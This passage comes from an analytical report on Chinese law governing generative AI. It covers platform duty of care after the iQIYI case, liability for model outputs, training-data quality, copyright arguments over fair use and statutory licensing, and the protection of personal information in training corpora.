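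Zhang and Wang's factors lead to much the same questions but would require more evidence about costs. In the following example, every figure except the 1.5 million yuan award is invented. Suppose that the award equals the true loss, and that comparing uploads with the show would have prevented 80 per cent of it. Infringement had already begun, so its probability was close to 1, and the comparison was worth about 1.2 million yuan. If the software and staff cost 300,000 yuan and wrongly blocked clips cost users another 200,000, ByteDance should have made the comparison. For an obscure drama with the same potential loss but only a 5 per cent chance that anyone uploads it, the benefit falls to 60,000 yuan, and waiting for a notice is reasonable. In reality, a platform would spread the cost of a filter over thousands of shows, which strengthens the case for having one.

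The harm to users should also be weighed. The Nankai author points out that some clips showed only fragments of the drama and may have been lawful, and that blocking them hurts users and can even hurt the copyright owner, who loses publicity. The court's test of effectiveness gives a platform little reason to protect such clips. Zhang and Wang's right to restoration gives it a reason, provided that appeals are decided while a show is still on the air.

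### When the model writes the content

In iQIYI's case, somebody else had cut and uploaded the clips. A chatbot or image generator produces the material itself after a user types a request, and it may produce something the user never wanted. Article 1197 fits these tools awkwardly because it is written for a user who infringes and a service that fails to stop them.

Xiong nevertheless argues that generative platforms still count as network service providers under current law, and that courts should apply the safe-harbour rules to them by analogy. Some courts have gone further. Cai describes a case in which users of an AI companion app uploaded the name and pictures of a public figure surnamed He and together trained a character to talk like that person. The company invoked the safe harbour, but the court rejected this defence because the company's rules and algorithms had organised and encouraged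 users to create such characters, and it profited from the result. The court held the company directly liable as a joint creator, whereas ByteDance had only assisted.

Providers have a serious objection to any such liability because nobody can foresee every output. A recommendation service can inspect a video before promoting it, but the provider of a model has no finished set of answers to inspect, and a small change in the wording of a request may change the result. If providers had to pay for each unlawful sentence, they might refuse many harmless requests or withdraw the service.

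But a duty of care does not require anyone to foresee each output. ByteDance had good reason to know that users were uploading a hit show in large numbers, so it did not need to know the address of every clip. A company that runs an image generator can likewise expect requests for famous cartoon characters, even if it cannot predict the pictures. Xiong offers a workable threshold, under which changing the model's parameters can count as a necessary measure if a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content. This is much narrower than the April 2023 draft, which required retraining or similar measures after any output that broke the rules.

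The Hangzhou Internet Court took a compatible approach in a case about the Japanese superhero Ultraman. According to Cai, the court was fairly lenient about using works in training and stricter about output, because output reaches the public and can spread an infringement.

Zhang and Wang wrote about recommendation services, but their factors would also help here. Blocking a famous character's name takes little effort and prevents a likely harm, so a provider that doesn't do it looks careless. Retraining a large model because of one odd picture is expensive and may prevent little harm. A sensible duty would therefore grow with the evidence. The provider would filter obvious risks from the start, respond promptly to complaints, and change the model when the same fault keeps returning.

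This reply is weaker for harms that happen once and without warning. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a private citizen whom its developer has never heard of. Once the citizen complains, the provider can block the false statement, and Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires it to act on unlawful content it discovers. But the citizen may already have lost a job by then. Under a fault-based rule, the citizen could recover damages only by showing that the provider had neglected some general precaution, such as testing how often the model falsely accuses real people. Strict liability, which requires no fault, would compensate the citizen, but the providers' objection would then apply in full.

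## Training data: quality, copyright and personal information

Developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of it collected from the web. Article 7 of the Interim Measures is the main rule in the three sets on what data they may use. It covers whether the data are good enough, whether copyright allows the provider to use them, and whether the provider had a lawful basis for using any personal information in them. These are separate questions, and their answers can differ. For example, an accurate newspaper report may be under copyright, and a post with no personal information may be inaccurate.

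The table draws on Han Kun's comparison of the two versions and on the official text of the Measures.

| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Provider is responsible for the lawfulness of its data sources | Provider must use data and foundation models from lawful sources |
| Copyright | Data must not contain content that infringes intellectual property | Provider must not infringe others' intellectual property |
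| Personal information | Consent, or another ground in a statute or administrative regulation | The same |
| Quality | Provider must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve quality and make data more so |
| Explaining the data | Provider describes source, scale, type and quality when regulators require it | Provider explains source, scale, type and annotation rules during inspections; officials must keep secrets |

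Kawashima sees no major change between the draft and the final text in the items on copyright and personal information. That is right for personal information, but the copyright wording changed significantly. The draft required that the data contain no infringing content, so a provider could not use data that included a magazine article pasted into a forum without permission, even if copyright law allowed training. The final text requires that the provider itself not infringe copyright, so compliance with this item depends on whether training does. The Measures also require data to come from a "lawful source", which they do not define, and a site full of pirated articles may not qualify.

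The final text also applies to fewer organisations. The draft covered research and development, while Article 2 now exempts anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In *平衡与发展*, a law-firm commentary on the final text, Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023) consider this a great relief for companies still developing a model. The relief may be temporary, because a company becomes a provider when it launches its model, and Article 7 covers pre-training.

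### Quality: from a guarantee to an effort

No company could have given the guarantee in the draft, because no company can check billions of sentences, and many of them, such as jokes, novels and opinions, are not meant to be true. The four qualities can also conflict, since removing every doubtful statement makes the data less diverse.

Training a model on accurate data does not guarantee that its output will be accurate. In a talk summarised by Beijing Normal University Law School, Wu Jia said the draft regulates in advance by requiring training data to be true, and distinguished two kinds of "hallucination", the false statements that models produce. As the terms are usually used, a closed-domain hallucination contradicts a text the user has supplied, and an open-domain one gets a fact about the world wrong. A model trained only on true sentences can do either, for instance by attaching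 one person's date of birth to another's name.

People from industry and government research made similar objections at Renmin. Kawashima cites the institute's report, published on 29 April 2023, on an academic conference that the university hosted about two weeks after the draft came out. Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, said that the demand for accurate output conflicted with how generative AI works, and that early supervision should concentrate on unlawful uses instead. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry, objected to a blanket requirement that training data and output be true. These are the speakers' own opinions, but the institute published them while the CAC was still taking comments, before the 10 May deadline. Comments by the institute's own scholars on the draft's data article are hard to find in the legal press.

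Kawashima's explanation for the softer final text is partly inference. The CAC, whose main concern is public opinion, had drafted rules that neglected AI development, and Kawashima supposes that developers and other ministries objected strongly. On 28 April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for paying attention to general-purpose AI, creating an environment for innovation and preventing risks. The CAC approved the Measures on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed. Kawashima also cites as evidence the final text's additional signatories and its wording, which now balances development and security.

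The Politburo's statement is the strongest of this evidence, because it came at the right time and from a body the CAC could not ignore. The added signatories are weaker evidence, since the Algorithm Provisions also gained signatories between the draft and the final text.

The final duty still has some force. Kawashima says the security requirements of February 2024 are in effect a guide to applying the Measures. They require a provider to check each source before and after collecting from it, and bar it from using the source if more than 5 per cent of the material is unlawful or harmful. The provider must also filter all its data for such material, for example by keyword. A forum where six posts in a hundred are unlawful or harmful therefore may not be used, even if the other 94 are accurate. The 5 per cent limit is far easier to apply than a guarantee of truth, but it mainly measures how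 much of the material is unlawful or harmful, rather than how accurate it is.

Article 8 covers annotation, in which people label data so that a model can learn from it. Providers must write clear rules for annotators, train them and check samples of their work. These requirements are practical for companies to meet and for inspectors to verify.

There was also an economic reason to relax the standard. Lin Tao's 2025 study of China's training data supply, *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, finds that the data are too few, often poor in quality and scattered. Lin recommends being lenient about what goes into a model and strict about what comes out, with an exemption from intellectual property claims. Article 6 of the Measures addresses the shortage more mildly, by promoting shared platforms for training data and the orderly opening of public data.

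### The argument that copyright permits training

Work by Zhang Jiyu, Wang Saifei or Ding Xiaodong on copyright in model training is hard to find. Zhang and Wang's four factors for recommendation services do not settle whether a developer may copy a work to train a model on it. Scholars elsewhere have developed arguments on that question.

The copyright discussion starts from Article 24 of the Copyright Law, which lists the uses that need neither permission nor payment. English-language writers often call these fair use, although the American doctrine is more open-ended. Xiao (2023), in *Generative AI Services in China*, points out that the list has no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Xiao reads the thirteenth and last item as letting only legislators, not courts deciding case by case, add exceptions.

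An article indexed under the surname Zhang, which is too common to identify Zhang Jiyu, argues for treating training as fair use. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. A model learns patterns of language and creative style. It does not store the works or directly reproduce them.
2. The copying that takes place during training is therefore incidental, and it is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose.
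3. The copying does not unreasonably harm copyright owners, which the article supports with an empirical study.
4. Developers cannot buy the permissions they need, because the market for training licences has failed.
5. China should therefore recognise training as fair use, through an exception in the regulations that implement the Copyright Law or in a future AI law.

The claim about patterns describes a finished model better than it describes training. To train on an article, a developer first has to load it, analyse it and store it on a server. Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, a law-firm guide to AI disputes, think a court may well find that this infringes the right of reproduction. Models can also repeat passages from their training data. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) make a more careful argument in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. They accept that a model may "memorise"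 material in its parameters, but regard the copying as fair if the model does not spread the original and the developer used no more than was reasonable and necessary.

Much then depends on whether training counts as a new purpose. In *大模型语料训练合理使用问题研究* (2024), Yi Jiming of Peking University argues that transformative use now has an independent place in fair use, and that the test has shifted from what the user intended to whether the use actually advances technology and society. This test is very generous, since almost any successful model would pass it, but Yi accepts that some kinds of training infringe copyright.

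Whether training harms copyright owners depends on which kinds of harm are counted. A model that summarises the news well can take readers from a newspaper without repeating any of its sentences. Including a single novel in a vast collection may not reduce the author's sales, and leaving it out would hardly affect the model. Hu Kaizhong is a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and deputy director of a research centre under the National Copyright Administration. At a symposium in July 2026 he argued that most AI training in China does not meet the legal standard for fair use, according to MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026).

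*论大模型训练数据的合理使用*, by the Renmin scholar Li Mingxuan (2025), supports the claim of market failure, but for property rights in data, such as a website's claim to what it has collected, rather than for copyright. Negotiating with every holder of these rights costs too much because there are so many of them and it is hard to trace who used what. Li concludes that developers should be free to train on such data, because society gains and the holders' market interests generally do not suffer. The same reasoning applies to the copyrights of millions of amateur authors, but it is weaker for a large publisher, which a developer can contact directly.

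Even if all these premises hold, the exception still needs a place in Chinese law. Yi thinks courts can apply fair use to training under the present framework. Wu Handong (2024), in *数据信息分析合理性认定的版权规则*, in effect disagrees, and proposes a new exception that would let owners opt out, make developers disclose their data and provide appropriate compensation. Cao Xinming and Fan Ye (2024), in *生成式人工智能数据训练的合理使用规则研究*, would rely on the list's last item to write the exception into the implementing regulations. Under two conditions they take from international copyright law, the use must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner's legitimate interests. This route seems the soundest because the State Council issues those regulations, whereas Article 7 is only part of a departmental rule.

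### A licence with payment

Under a statutory licence, the law itself gives permission to use a work and the user owes a fee. *生成式人工智能训练数据利用作品的法定许可*, a 2025 article, proposes such a licence for training. It agrees that fair use would solve the problem of obtaining permission, but objects that copyright owners would go uncompensated. It argues that a statutory licence would remove the need to negotiate, still compensate owners, and prevent a company with a large stock of copyrights from shutting its rivals out of the market. The article proposes a dedicated AI law to set the scope, prices and method of payment, and would keep fair use alongside the licence.

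Cao and Fan raise the main objection, that the licence is expensive to run. Xiao adds that owners might be able to opt out of it, and doubts that China's state-controlled bodies for collecting copyright fees could handle so many works. In a hypothetical case where a developer owes 10 million yuan for 100 million forum posts, each post earns 0.1 yuan, far less than the cost of finding its author, but an annual payment to a publisher with 200,000 articles in the collection is quite practical.

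Chinese law had not settled the matter by 2026. Kawashima notes that an April 2024 model law by academic experts included both fair use and a statutory licence, but it had no official status. The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but had released no draft by February 2025. The courts give limited guidance. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成*, a 2025 comparison of the Ultraman case with an American case over the legal database Westlaw, finds that the two cases reached opposite results on fair use in training. It recommends that Chinese legislators or the Supreme People's Court clarify the rule.

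### Zhang Xinbao on personal information

Article 7 permits the use of personal information with consent or on any other ground in a statute or administrative regulation. For a company that scrapes the web, the most useful alternative to consent is in the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows it to process already public information within a "reasonable scope".

Zhang Xinbao (2024) makes the most developed Renmin argument on this point in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*. The paper lists Zhang at the law school and its centre for civil and commercial law, so this report treats Zhang as a colleague of the institute's scholars. Zhang starts from support for innovation and proposes interpreting the statute more loosely, or making exceptions to it, at the training stage.

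Zhang would interpret the purpose of disclosing already public information broadly enough to include training. Developers still need consent to use other information, but Zhang would make it easier to obtain by adjusting the rules on notice and loosening the principle that a company may use information only for its stated purpose. People would keep their rights to make requests about their information, although Zhang accepts that the technology limits what a provider can do. In return, providers would have strict security duties.

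Zhang wants regulators rather than courts to lead. If training still harms someone, the provider could defend itself by showing that it met the regulators' requirements and so was not at fault. This defence would be valuable because Article 69 of the statute makes a company liable unless it proves that it was not at fault.

*生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制*, a 2024 article on the risks of generative AI, makes a serious case against the looser reading. It argues that such systems can hardly stay within a "reasonable scope", whether judged by the original purpose or by the setting in which people shared the information. A model has no single purpose, and its developer cannot foresee what people will ask it. The article too favors adapting the rules to generative AI, so the disagreement is largely about whether the present statute already permits training. The article is more convincing on that point,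 because if the purpose of disclosure can include training a general-purpose model, it is hard to think of a use that it excludes.

Ye Xiongbiao (2025) argues in *生成式人工智能背景下的个人信息保护* that the existing rules protect users poorly and cannot control the wider risks. Ye calls for binding duties on those who design, develop and provide generative AI systems.

A provider relying on the compliance defence must still win the point in dispute, because Article 7 merely repeats the requirement of consent or another legal ground. The defence would help more if regulators set specific measures, which they may soon do. In August 2026 Caixin Global's *China's AI Boom Raises the Stakes for Personal Data Protection* (2026) reported that the CAC was taking comments on draft rules for companies that handle personal information on a large scale. The measures include encryption, access controls and removing identifying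 details. A court can check whether a company took these measures, but taking them would not show that it was entitled to the information.

### A model trained on forum posts

Suppose a company scrapes a public forum for car owners and trains a chatbot on the posts. One member has reviewed a car under her real name, another has pasted a whole magazine article, and a third has accused a named mechanic of fraud.

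The April draft would have required the company to guarantee that the accusation was true, which it has no way to check. The final text requires it to make a reasonable effort to improve data quality, perhaps by checking samples and leaving out sections where members insult each other.

If training is fair use, the company owes the reviewer and the magazine nothing. Under a statutory licence, the magazine could collect a worthwhile sum, but the reviewer's share would be too small to send. This suggests combining the two approaches by exempting scattered amateur posts and paying professional publishers. Wu's opt-out would help the magazine less than it seems, because a notice on the magazine's own website would not appear on copies pasted elsewhere.

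The forum's operator may also object. Ye Zhihao and colleagues warn that mass scraping can be unfair competition if it substantially replaces the original service or free-rides on another company's data. Li's exception would provide a defence against the operator's claim to the data, but not against the magazine's copyright claim or anyone's claim over personal information. Wang Wanqing (2026) recommends in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径* that a developer whose scraping affects such competitive interests obtain the data with permission, through the site's programming interface.

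On personal information, Zhang Xinbao's reading fits the reviewer's case best. The reviewer chose to make her name and opinion public, and a broad view of her purpose might include training. If she had posted in a members-only section, the company would need her consent. The mechanic, however, never chose to publish anything. The accuser did, and it is doubtful that a court should use the accuser's purpose to justify how the mechanic's name is used.

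Wang would require developers to disclose their training data after launch, so that people can intervene. The mechanic could then at least discover that the company had used the forum, and ask the company to delete the post. Deleting the post from the stored collection is simple, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder, and the company may only be able to block answers that mention the mechanic. The safest course in 2026 is to license the posts from the forum, remove names and drop pasted articles before training starts.
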